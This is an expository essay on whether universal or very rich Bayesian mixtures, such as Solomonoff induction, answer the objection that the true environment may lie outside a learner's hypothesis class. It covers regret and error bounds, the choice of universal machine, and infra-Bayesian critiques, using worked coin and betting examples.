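# Do universal or very rich Bayesian mixtures answer the non-realizability objection?

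## Bayesian mixtures and the objection that the truth may be missing from them

A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses, each with a weight that rises or falls with its success on the data so far. Mathematicians have proved strong results about such mixtures, but most of the proofs assume that the process generating the data is one of the hypotheses. The non-realizability objection is that this assumption is false for any learner in the real world. One common answer is to make the collection of hypotheses enormous, up to every process that a computer program could describe, so that it contains the true process or at least something close to it.

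### Hypotheses, weights and updating

A hypothesis, or environment, is a probability distribution ν over whole sequences of observations, such as coin flips. For coin flips, it gives every string x of heads and tails a probability ν(x). It need not describe any mechanism; *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" for the same mathematical object. A deterministic process also counts, since it gives probability 1 to a single sequence and 0 to all others. The true environment is written μ.

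Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a prior weight w(ν), a positive number, and the weights sum to 1. The mixture ξ is the weighted average:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν in the class.

Suppose the class contains only two hypotheses about a coin. One is that the coin is fair, with prior weight 0.9, and the other is that it is bent and lands heads 80% of the time, with prior weight 0.1. Now three heads come up in a row, which has probability 0.125 under the first hypothesis and 0.512 under the second. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.1125 and 0.0512, which add up to 0.1637, the mixture's probability for three heads. By Bayes' rule, the bent coin's posterior weight, meaning its weight after the data, is its share of this total, or 31%. The mixture's probability for a fourth head is now 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.59. After ten heads in a row, the bent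 coin would hold 92% of the weight.

If the coin really is fair, or lands heads 80% of the time, the case is realizable, meaning that the true environment is in the class and has positive prior weight. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that the mixture's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

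If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the case is non-realizable, or misspecified. The posterior can shift weight between the 50% and 80% hypotheses, but it can never put any on 70%, because multiplying a prior weight of zero by any likelihood gives zero. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, describe this situation with two nested classes. The learner works with Θ, while the true process belongs to the larger class Φ and may lie outside Θ.

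### Scoring the predictions

The usual score for comparing predictors in this literature is log loss. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits if it was certain of the right outcome, 1 bit if it gave that outcome a probability of one half, and about 3.3 bits if it gave one tenth. Losses add up over time, so a predictor's total loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole string.

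Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. For the 70% coin, the extra loss is about 0.04 bits per flip with the bent-coin hypothesis and about 0.12 bits per flip with the fair-coin hypothesis, so the bent coin is the nearer of the two false hypotheses in KL divergence.

Regret is a predictor's total loss minus the total loss of the best predictor in some comparison class, both measured on the observed data, so its definition doesn't require a true distribution. On the three heads above, the mixture's loss is 2.6 bits and the bent coin's is 1.0, so the mixture's regret is 1.6 bits. Its regret relative to the bent coin never exceeds 3.3 bits, however many flips follow, because the mixture always gives a string at least a tenth of the probability that the bent coin gives it (a property called dominance).

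KL divergence measures how far a predictor's distribution is from the true one, while regret measures how much worse the predictor does than the best member of its comparison class. A predictor can therefore have almost no regret and still predict badly, if everything in its comparison class predicts badly too.

### Three coin sequences

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates misspecification with a very old mixture. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered trials that are independent of each other and have the same unknown chance of success, with every value of that chance equally likely beforehand. For a coin, this means a class containing every possible fixed bias. Rathmanner and Hutter derive what follows. Averaging over all the biases, a particular string of n flips with s heads and f tails has probability s!f!/(n+1)!. Dividing the probability of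 the string with one more head by the probability of the string itself gives the rule of succession:

probability that the next flip is heads = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

In the first of the three sequences, the coin really does have a fixed bias. The rule's prediction then converges to that bias, and the case counts as realizable. (Strictly, a prior spread over a continuum gives no exact bias a positive weight. It does give positive weight to every small interval around the true one, and Rathmanner and Hutter report that similar guarantees hold, with a bound that grows slowly with n.)

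The second sequence alternates strictly, with tails on odd flips and heads on even ones. No coin of fixed bias behaves like this, so the prior is misspecified. The predicted probability of heads still converges to one half. This is the best prediction in the class and matches the overall frequency of heads, but it misses the alternation entirely.

The third sequence comes in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. The first fifteen flips contain 5 heads and 10 tails, so the rule then gives tails a probability of (10 + 1)/(15 + 2) = 11/17, or about 0.65, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. By the end of that run the rule gives heads a probability of two thirds, and the next 32 flips are all tails.

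| Flips so far | Heads / tails | Probability of one more of the same | What comes next | Flips of the new run before the rule is back at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 / 2 | heads, 0.67 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 15 | 5 / 10 | tails, 0.65 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 31 | 21 / 10 | heads, 0.67 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 63 | 21 / 42 | tails, 0.66 | 64 heads | 21 |

More data does not help, because the rule favors the wrong outcome for about a third of every run, and the runs keep getting longer. The posterior never stops shifting between a bias of roughly two thirds heads and one of roughly one third. Gelb concludes that the rule never yields a good approximation to this environment, although it finds a reasonable one for strict alternation.

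That contrast depends on the score, though. Laplace's formula for the probability of a string contains only the numbers of heads and tails, so the order of the flips doesn't affect the total log loss. Over 31 flips, the rule's log loss is about 33.2 bits on the alternating sequence and about 30.4 bits on the doubling runs, so it is slightly lower in the supposedly worse case. In both cases the rule finishes within 2.3 bits of the best fixed-bias coin chosen with hindsight, so its regret is small, but a predictor that knew the pattern would have had zero loss. The doubling runs are special because they have no stable frequency for the posterior to converge to, and the predictions keep swinging to the wrong side.

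### The objection and the reply

Nobody would use Laplace's rule on a sequence with such an obvious pattern. The objection is that every real learner's hypotheses leave out some pattern, obvious or not. The general argument is that guarantees for Bayesian learners assume a grain of truth, but the real world is not among the hypotheses of any learner that someone could build, so the guarantees do not apply. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, count this among the basic problems for an agent that is part of the world it has to model.

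Defenders of mixtures state the assumption openly. Rathmanner and Hutter write that the only restriction on the class is that "it must contain the true environment". In practice, people often ignore this restriction. Ryabko (2019) observes in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that forecasters often choose a model because it is easy to use, and that models treating the data as independent draws remain among the most common even where they are plainly wrong. Laplace's example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, although sunrises on different days are clearly not independent.

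Adding the missing hypothesis easily fixes the problem with the doubling runs. If "the runs double in length" gets a prior weight of one in a thousand and Laplace's mixture gets the rest, the new hypothesis ends up with 98% of the posterior weight after fifteen flips, because those flips have probability 1 under it and about 1 in 48,000 under Laplace's mixture. The probability of heads on the sixteenth flip rises from 0.35 to 0.99.

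The reply to the objection extends this repair as far as possible, but it cannot cover every conceivable process. Ryabko explains that for any predictor, there is a sequence that always continues with the outcome to which the predictor gave the lower probability. If the outcomes are coin flips, the predictor's loss on such a sequence is at least 1 bit per flip, which is no better than guessing. Some restriction is therefore necessary, and defenders of the reply choose computability, which admits every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate.

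The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A typical random number of a thousand digits has high complexity, because the program has to contain the digits. The universal mixture is named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the approach in 1964. It includes all computable environments and gives each environment ν a weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The formal definition uses a slightly wider class of environments. Strict alternation and the doubling runs both have short programs, so each has a fairly large weight from the start.

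People who give this reply may mean either of two things by it.

The first version rests on the claim that the world is a computable process. If it is, the class contains the truth, because every computable process has positive weight. The learner then gets the full realizable guarantee, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities.

In the second version, the world may be uncomputable, or outside the class for some other reason, but some member of the class predicts it well, and the mixture will do nearly as well as that member. Consider a "sticky" coin that repeats its last result with probability 0.9. It is a false account of the doubling runs, which follow an exact schedule and involve no chance. Yet its total log loss on the first 31 flips is about 18 bits, against 30 for Laplace's rule, and in the long run its average loss falls towards 0.15 bits per flip. A mixture that contained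 the sticky coin but not the exact schedule would still predict most flips well.

Sterkenburg calls the properties behind the two versions universal reliability and universal optimality. A predictor is universally reliable if it converges to the truth whenever the truth is computable, and universally optimal if its loss stays close to that of any computable predictor, whatever the data. Ryabko similarly distinguishes the realizable problem, where the class is a set of candidate truths, from the non-realizable problem, where it is a set of predictors to compete with. The second version of the reply assumes less about how the data arise, but its guarantee is only relative to the class, so it is useful only if some member of the class predicts well. The guarantee also depends on how loss is measured, and these results usually use log loss.

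The dispute matters in practice for AI safety because some proposed systems would rest their safety on a posterior over world models, that is, hypotheses about how the world works and responds to actions. Bengio (2023), in the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, looked for quantitative guarantees of safety "based on Bayesian posteriors", an aim shared by the later Scientist AI design. Gelb's introductory post on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, lists situations in which an AI's prior could hardly contain the truth: the AI runs on hardware that belongs to the world it is modelling, it may modify itself, and it may face other agents that are modelling it in turn.

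Which version of the reply holds matters a good deal to a designer. If the true world has positive weight, the system's estimates of harm from the course it is following will in time approach the true probabilities. If the class contains only a near neighbour of the true world, the accuracy of those estimates depends on where the two differ. The sticky coin has a low average loss per flip because the runs get longer and switches become rare. But it gets every switch badly wrong, with a confidence of 0.9, and a safety case may be about an event of that kind.

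## The case that a universal mixture contains or matches the truth

Solomonoff proved the main theorem about his universal mixture in 1978. If a computable process μ generates the data, the expected sum of the squared errors in the mixture's predictions is at most about K(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence runs. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents this as the key result justifying the method's use on long sequences of low complexity.

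Marcus Hutter has given the fullest defence based on this theorem. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), he argues that ordinary Bayesian statistics leaves open which hypotheses to include and how to weight them, and that Solomonoff's mixture settles both questions for every prediction problem at once.

### Dominance

The whole case rests on one inequality. The mixture's probability for a string x is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), and none of them is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

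ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), for every string x and every hypothesis ν in the class.

This is dominance, the property that kept the two-coin mixture within 3.3 bits of the bent coin. It holds wherever x came from, and the factor w(ν) is the same for ten flips as for ten billion. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) point out in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the convergence proofs for universal induction need only dominance.

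### From dominance to a limit on total error

Suppose that μ is in the class. Dominance then gives μ(x)/ξ(x) ≤ 1/w(μ) for every string x. Taking logarithms, and averaging over the strings of length n that μ generates, gives

D_n(μ‖ξ) = E[ln (μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ ln (1/w(μ)).

The left side is the KL divergence over the first n observations. Hutter works with natural logarithms, so his unit is about 1.44 bits.

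D_n is the sum, over all n steps, of the expected divergence between μ's forecast and the mixture's forecast for that step. This holds because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

The last move is from divergence to squared error. For two forecasts of a coin flip, p and q, the KL divergence is always at least 2(p − q)², which is the squared error on heads plus the squared error on tails. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.8, for example, the squared error is 0.02 and the divergence is 0.028. Adding up over all steps gives

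total expected squared error ≤ D_∞(μ‖ξ) ≤ ln (1/w(μ)).

The universal mixture gives μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so the right side becomes K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ). Hutter notes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) that the same limit holds for several other measures of distance between forecasts.

A finite total over an endless sequence is a strong guarantee, because an infinite list of non-negative numbers can have a finite sum only if the numbers shrink towards zero. If the truth has a 100-bit program, the limit on the total is 69, and every forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total. The expected number of such misses is therefore at most about 3,500, even if the sequence never ends.

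If the truth μ is deterministic, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong outcomes add up to at most ln (1/w(μ)) over the entire sequence. For the doubling runs of heads and tails, with a prior weight of one in a thousand, that sum is at most about 6.9. The mixture can also learn patterns that a person couldn't spot. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π. A short program generates this sequence, so the universal mixture would come to predict it.

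Hutter extends the guarantee from forecasts to decisions. At every step, a forecaster gives an answer and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the answer and the outcome. One forecaster chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss according to the mixture, and another knows μ and uses it instead. The square roots of their total expected losses differ by at most the square root of 2 ln (1/w(μ)), which is about 11.8 for the 100-bit truth. If the forecaster who knows μ has a total expected loss of 1,000,000, the one using the mixture has at most about 1,024,000, and the ratio gets closer to 1 as the losses grow.

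### One prior for every computable truth

This derivation holds whichever member of the class is true. The forecaster fixes one set of weights before seeing any data, and those weights give every computable environment its own limit on total error. There are infinitely many weights, all positive, and they must add up to no more than 1. Kraft's inequality ensures this, provided that no program is the beginning of another.

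The limit also doesn't depend on the number of observations, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how long the sequence will be or adjust the prior as data come in.

Predicting sunrises shows what the larger class adds. Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million days, and his rule makes the next sunrise almost certain. But the rule gives k further sunrises after n a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls to about one half for the next 5,000 years and to zero for all of the future, however many sunrises have already occurred. This is because the hypothesis that the sun always rises is a single value in a continuum of biases and has zero prior weight. The universal class includes that hypothesis as a very short program with substantial prior weight, so its posterior weight approaches 1 if the sun keeps rising.

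Hutter makes a similar point about theories that nobody has thought of yet. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein found the theory that explains it. A Bayesian whose class did not include general relativity would have had to add it and choose its prior after seeing the evidence. The universal class includes every computable theory from the start, and the prior weight of each depends only on its complexity. A theory built to fit the data by listing them is long, so its prior weight is small.

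The prior is also close to the best available. Hutter shows that, for any other prior w′ that a short program can compute, K(μ) is at most log₂ (1/w′(μ)) plus the length of that program, up to a constant. The other prior therefore cannot give a much better limit for any μ. He also argues by counting that, for most environments, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

The limit can still be large when μ is complex, but a little data may remove some of that complexity. Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. The limit on total error is useless here, since it allows something like a million errors. After the first image, the limit on later errors depends on the complexity of μ given that image, which is small because a very short program can copy the image. This limit is ln 2 times the sum of that conditional complexity and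 K(n), the complexity of the number of observations so far.

### When the truth is only nearby

So far μ has been in the class, which is the assumption that critics reject. The derivation hardly changes without it. Take any member ν of the class and write the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) as μ(x)/ν(x) times ν(x)/ξ(x). Dominance limits the second factor to 1/w(ν), so taking logarithms and averaging gives

D_n(μ‖ξ) ≤ D_n(μ‖ν) + ln (1/w(ν)).

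The first term is the distance from the truth to its neighbour ν, and the second is the penalty for not knowing in advance to use ν. This holds for any μ.

If the class in the 70% coin example contains only the fair coin and the 80% coin, predicting 1,000 flips with the 80% coin gives an expected extra loss of about 41 bits, and the mixture's is at most 44 bits. However many flips there are, the mixture's expected loss exceeds the 80% coin's by at most 3 bits. But the 80% coin's extra loss grows by about 0.04 bits with every flip, so the mixture keeps up with its best member while continuing to accumulate that member's error.

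A richer class reduces the error by including a hypothesis closer to the truth. Suppose that the class also contains a coin with a bias of 70.1%, with a prior weight of one in a million. Over a million flips, the coin's mismatch with the truth adds about 3.4 bits to the bound, and its low prior weight adds another 20. The mixture's total extra loss is then at most about 23 bits, compared with a bound of over 40,000 bits for the smaller class. The inequality holds for every ν, so the smallest right-hand side gives the tightest bound, and the ν that achieves it can change as the data grow.

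To be near μ in this sense, ν must give positive probability to everything that μ allows. Otherwise the divergence is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound. Strict alternation, for example, is not near a process that alternates but slips once in a thousand flips, because it gives the slips probability zero. The universal class also contains "alternation with a slip rate of one in a thousand", which allows the slips and needs a program only a few bits longer.

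### Competing with every computable predictor

The same inequality can be read without any true distribution. For a particular string x, dominance gives

log₂ (1/ξ(x)) − log₂ (1/ν(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/w(ν)).

The left side is the mixture's regret relative to ν. The inequality holds on every sequence, not just on average, even if an opponent chose the sequence to make the mixture predict badly. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a recent version for machines, in which the universal mixture's log loss exceeds any other machine's by less than the length of the program that makes the universal machine imitate that machine.

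On this reading, computability is a limit on the rival forecasters. This is much easier to accept than a limit on the world, since any forecasting method that people could write down and run is a computer program. Sterkenburg compares the idea with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no method was sure to succeed, because nature might be too irregular, but he tried to show that induction would succeed if any method did. His own rule did not convincingly achieve this. The universal mixture comes closer, because its total loss is low whenever some computable predictor's is.

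Sterkenburg also shows that the mixture falls short of Reichenbach's hope, because it does not always converge to the right outcomes on sequences where some computable predictor does. Suppose a predictor loses 1/t bits at step t. Its forecasts converge, but its total loss grows without limit, though very slowly. The regret inequality allows the mixture's total loss to grow just as slowly without its forecasts converging, since it can make occasional large errors between long stretches of near-perfect forecasts.

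### A coin with an incomputable bias

The usual test case for a truth outside the universal class is a coin whose bias is an incomputable number, meaning one whose digits no program can print. There are only countably many programs, so almost every number between 0 and 1 is incomputable. The universal mixture, written M here, gives no weight to the process of flipping such a coin. Laplace's rule still predicts the coin well, which sets a minimum standard for M.

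Hutter shows that it doesn't. Laplace's class consists mostly of incomputable biases, but the average over all of them is the formula s!f!/(n + 1)!, which takes a few lines of code. The whole of Laplace's mixture is therefore a single computable distribution, and M contains it as one hypothesis among others. Using it as the neighbour gives, for every μ,

D_n(μ‖M) ≤ D_n(μ‖ξ) + K(ξ) ln 2, up to a constant,

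where ξ is now any computable mixture. M does at most K(ξ) ln 2 worse than ξ, and K(ξ) is often small. Since Laplace's extra loss per flip shrinks to zero whatever the bias, M's does too.

Comparing M with a single computable bias near the true one gives the same answer. A bias written to ten binary digits is computable, has a short description, and is accurate enough for about a million flips. Each further digit adds roughly one bit to the program and makes the bias accurate enough for four times as many flips. The extra loss of M therefore grows by about one bit each time the data quadruple, as Laplace's does.

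For a computable bias, M has an advantage in the long run. By Hutter's formula, Laplace's expected extra loss on a fair coin is about 10 bits after a million flips and 20 bits after a trillion, and it grows without limit. M's stays below a fixed limit because "the coin is fair" is one of its hypotheses. More generally, if any computable predictor's average extra loss shrinks to zero in some environment, computable or not, then M's does too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise allows that Solomonoff induction may converge on some incomputable measures.

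### Whether incomputable worlds can be ignored

Hutter also thinks the question is mostly academic. He argues that the computable distributions are the largest class that matters from a computational point of view, and that finding an incomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. In its original form, this thesis is that a computer could carry out any calculation a person could do by fixed rules. Rathmanner and Hutter add that physics describes the world by precise rules and that every physical system we know of is computable. Random systems can also be computable, since an environment counts as computable if a program can calculate its probabilities. For example, the class includes an atom that decays at random with a computable half-life.

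The objection is that this assumes something an account of induction was supposed to do without. Sterkenburg notes that computability, however general, still restricts how the data arise. Calling it universal means accepting something like a physical Church–Turing thesis, the view that nature is computable, which he finds hard to evaluate. The original thesis is about what people can calculate, so it doesn't directly support the physical one. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Recent work tends to state the assumption openly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the assumption that a computable measure generates the sequence, under which the universal mixture predicts accurately after enough observations.

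The objection is right about the first version of the reply, in which the mixture contains the truth. Every known physical system is computable, which is evidence for the assumption, but the known systems are the ones people could describe with calculable rules, so the sample is biased toward computable ones.

It does less damage to the second version. If the only incomputable things about the world are its constants, the mixture copes as it does with the coin. If the world is incomputable in some deeper way, the mixture still matches any computable forecaster on log loss, and people have no other kind of forecaster to offer. The defenders lose the promise of convergence to the truth, and with it any assurance that the best computable forecaster is a good one. (The universal mixture is itself incomputable, which causes separate trouble.)

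### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If machine U can simulate machine V using an interpreter of c bits, every program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer. Every object's complexity on U is therefore at most c bits more than on V. Switching from V to U raises the bound on total error by at most about c ln 2, regardless of the amount of data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of machine.

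A universal mixture can take a long time to match the truth, depending on the universal machine used to define it. Suppose an ordinary universal machine is modified so that it produces fair coin flips if the first bit of the program is 0, runs the rest of the program normally if the first thousand bits are all 1s, and produces nothing otherwise. This machine is still universal, but the fair coin now has a weight of about one half, and all the other hypotheses together have at most 2 to the power −1000. If every flip comes up heads, each one doubles the weight of "always heads" relative to the fair coin, but that hypothesis starts about a thousand doublings behind. The mixture will therefore keep giving heads a probability of about one half until it has seen roughly a thousand heads in a row.

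Hutter regards a constant of 100 as reasonable and "maybe even 2^30", but not 2^500. The constant for such a machine is about a thousand bits, so this behaviour is within these limits. With a preamble of 2^30 bits, the mixture would treat the run of heads as the output of a fair coin for about a billion flips, or 34 years at one flip per second.

A tidier definition would not exclude the example either. Wood and colleagues proved that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a set of weights. Every machine gives each hypothesis a weight that depends on the length of the machine's code for it. Conversely, every universal mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below is the Solomonoff prior of some machine. So choosing a machine involves the same freedom that Bayesians have always had in choosing a prior.

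Sterkenburg points out that for two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequences get longer. But for a fixed sequence, the difference can be any size, depending on which machines are chosen.

Defenders give two answers. The first is that natural machines have fairly short interpreters for each other, so the constants that arise in practice are small. This is plausible for the programming languages people use, but Rathmanner and Hutter concede that there is no agreed formal definition of "natural". The second is to put existing knowledge before the data. If the sequence begins with a record of everything science has observed, it is already long when the predictions start to matter. In the example above, a record containing well over a thousand bits of regularity would have made the mixture stop favoring the fair coin before the first flip.

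The second answer is good as long as the constant is smaller than the evidence in the record. It cannot rule out a worse machine with a longer preamble. In effect, it still requires that the prior not be extremely bad, though this is a much weaker requirement than a good prior.

### One observed sequence and an ideal predictor

The guarantees limit total error but constrain individual forecasts only loosely. Hutter found only a weak general limit on the error at a given step, and this error can behave oddly. After n sunrises, M assigns a dark morning a probability of roughly 2^−K(n). This probability is higher when n is 2^20, which has a short description, than for a typical n of similar size. The limit on total error keeps these peaks small and rare but doesn't determine when they occur.

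These guarantees are also for M itself and may not hold for an approximation of M. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies learned predictors of this kind and scores them by the same cumulative squared error that Solomonoff used. Suppose that the learned predictor is close to M on average over the sequences that M generates. If the truth μ has K(μ) = 20, dominance guarantees it only about a one-in-a-million share of that average. The predictor could then diverge from M by about 1,000 bits on the sequences that μ generates, even if its average divergence is only 0.001 bits.

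Finally, the guarantees cover only forecasts of the sequence the predictor observes. Hutter says that the aim in this setting is to predict the next symbol, and that identifying the true environment is not of interest. Two hypotheses that agree about everything observed keep their prior odds, however much they disagree about something that never happens. Suppose that under one hypothesis, opening a valve releases steam, and under another, it releases poison gas. As long as the valve stays shut, every inequality above holds, and the odds between steam and gas remain those the prior assigned.

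## The case that no usable mixture contains the real world

The universal mixture covers every computable world, but no computer can run it. A mixture that someone could run can include only hypotheses its hardware can compute, and the infra-Bayesian critics argue that the real world is never one of them. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion, and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism in response. Its hypotheses describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

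### A learner that cannot fit inside its own hypotheses

To update on an observation, a Bayesian learner has to calculate the probability that each hypothesis gave it. These calculations are part of running the learner, so no hypothesis can take more computation than the learner itself. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. A world that contains the learner can't be one of the hypotheses, because it includes all of the learner's computation plus everything else that happens in that world, and so takes more computation than the learner.

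A short description of the world would not get around this. Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program and ignores its running time. A program that plays perfect chess by following every possible game to the end is a few pages long, but it would not choose its first move before the stars burn out. The laws of physics may also be short but take too long to run. The universal mixture would then give the true world a large weight, but any version we could run would have to leave it out. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa, describes a similar gap in the ideal version. Running Solomonoff's mixture takes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and none of the mixture's own hypotheses contains one.

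Kosoy put the objection more sharply on the podcast AXRP: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." She thinks this belief is false, but the agents give it probability 1 because all their hypotheses have low complexity. Spreading the prior over more hypotheses doesn't help, because a weighted average of low-complexity hypotheses also has low complexity if the learner has the resources to compute it.

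Other agents make the problem worse. If Alice can model Bob perfectly, then Bob can't model Alice perfectly, because his model of her would include a perfect model of himself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version for repeated games. Each player assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, and looks for a strategy that does well against everything in that class. The strategy they find may lie outside the class, in which case at least one player's assumption about the other is false.

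These arguments refute the reply that a usable mixture contains an exact description of the world. But a hypothesis that needs little computation can still predict a world well, even when simulating that world would take far too much. Engineers, for example, predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, acknowledge that some guarantees for decision-makers allow for a gap between the world and the nearest model. They object that these guarantees typically need the model to be accurate in every situation, while realistic approximations are often inaccurate outside particular regions.

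### Learning a function without computing it

Irreflexivity doesn't quite settle even the exact case. Vinayak Pathak, later Kosoy's co-author, objected in a comment on Gelb's post that a learner may be able to identify a process that it can't simulate. His example has two hypotheses about a function that takes a network of points and lines and returns a number. One is that the number is the size of the largest clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other. The other is that it is the size of the largest independent set, a group in which no two points are joined. Both sizes are NP-hard to compute, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all large networks. But the learner can identify the right hypothesis with one question, by asking about a network of 20 points that are all joined to each other. The answer is 20 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

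The reply to Pathak was that such cases are contrived, and that it is "extremely implausible" that a class could be specified in practice, be feasible to learn, and include an exact description of the universe. People build learners because they don't know most of what the learner will need, so they have to start from a very broad and uninformative class, not from a pair of hypotheses where one is already known to be right.

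Pathak is right, as a matter of logic, that how hard single hypotheses are to compute doesn't determine how hard a class is to learn. But a learner that knows the function reports clique sizes still can't predict the answer for a large, tangled network, and a mixture's guarantees are all about prediction. The reply to him is a judgment of plausibility, not a theorem, although his own example doesn't meet its third condition.

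### Omega's bets

Having a hypothesis close to the truth protects a learner less when something in the world is predicting the learner. Gelb illustrates this with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. An agent called Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and the opponent, chooses which question to ask. The opponent can bet on yes or no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

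Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that neither the answers nor Omega's choice depend on how he bets. Whatever else he believes, once he hears the question, one of the two answers must have a probability of at least one half. Betting on that answer has an expected payoff of at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he bets. But Omega asks the question that Bob is going to get wrong, if there is one. Bob wins only when he would have been right about both, which has probability 0.25. His expected payoff is

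0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

He loses about 48 cents a round on average, though every bet looks favorable to him when he makes it. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that seem fair in advance but guarantee a loss.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, doesn't settle on one distribution. Her belief is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions (convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members). She rates each action by its lowest expected payoff over the set. Her set includes every rule that Omega might use to choose a question. Suppose she plans to bet yes whatever Omega asks. One member of the set then looks like this, with the four cases equally likely:

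| First answer | Second answer | Omega asks | Ingrid's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +1.10 |
| yes | no | the second | −1.00 |
| no | yes | the first | −1.00 |
| no | no | either | −1.00 |

Ingrid's expected payoff under this member is −0.475. For every other betting plan, some member gives an equally bad expected payoff. Declining pays 0 under every member, so she declines.

She refuses to bet because Omega can foresee her bets. If she tossed a coin that Omega couldn't predict after hearing the question, she would be right half the time under every distribution in the set and would earn 5 cents a round on average. Kosoy notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) that randomizing can beat every fixed choice under this decision rule. Diffractor and Kosoy work with deterministic agents, partly because a real agent may have no source of randomness that its environment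 can't read.

### The Bayesian's answer

Bob left out the hypotheses in which Omega's choice depends on his bet, but a Bayesian can include one. Suppose he gives a weight of 0.99 to "Omega chooses at random" and 0.01 to "Omega chooses against me". He doesn't need to know how Omega does it. The second hypothesis only has to predict that his bets lose three times out of four, which takes very little computation. Each loss multiplies its odds by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each win halves them. Betting stops being worthwhile once the second hypothesis's weight passes about 9.5%, where the expected gain of 0.905 × 0.05 roughly equals the expected loss of 0.095 × 0.475. Against the real Omega, Bob reaches that point after about twenty rounds on average, having lost a little under $10, and then declines further bets.

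Gelb anticipates part of this answer. Bob would have to accept an odd causal structure, in which the answers to the questions seem to depend on how he bets. That is a minor drawback for a hypothesis that predicts his winnings correctly.

Ingrid also loses some of her advantage if she starts with the same doubts as Bob. Infra-Bayesians can put a prior over several credal sets and value an action by the weighted average of its worst cases. With a weight of 0.01 on her original set and 0.99 on random choice, Ingrid values a bet at 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.475, or about 4 cents, so she accepts it. She declined immediately in Gelb's version because she put all her weight on the suspicious hypothesis.

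The Bayesian's answer fails if there is no time to learn. If the first bet is for Bob's life savings, only his prior can protect him. It can also fail if Omega's behaviour matches none of his hypotheses. If Omega chooses against Bob in every other round and at random in the rest, Bob wins 37.5% of his bets and loses about 21 cents a round. In KL divergence, 37.5% is slightly nearer to 50% than to 25%, so his posterior settles on "Omega chooses at random" and he keeps betting forever.

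Adding the hypothesis "I win 37.5% of the time" would protect Bob only until Omega changed its pattern again. An Omega that can compute Bob's entire posterior can consult it before every move, and by irreflexivity none of Bob's hypotheses describes that Omega exactly. One of them may still be accurate enough to make him stop, but a bound on his total log loss doesn't guarantee this. Ingrid's credal set covers all of these Omegas, which is a better argument for it than how quickly she refuses.

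### Laws about part of the world

A credal set can express a law that constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest unconstrained. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, places this approach between the realizable and non-realizable settings. For example, if every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, the matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give those zeros probability 1. The odd-numbered bits can follow any process, including an incomputable one.

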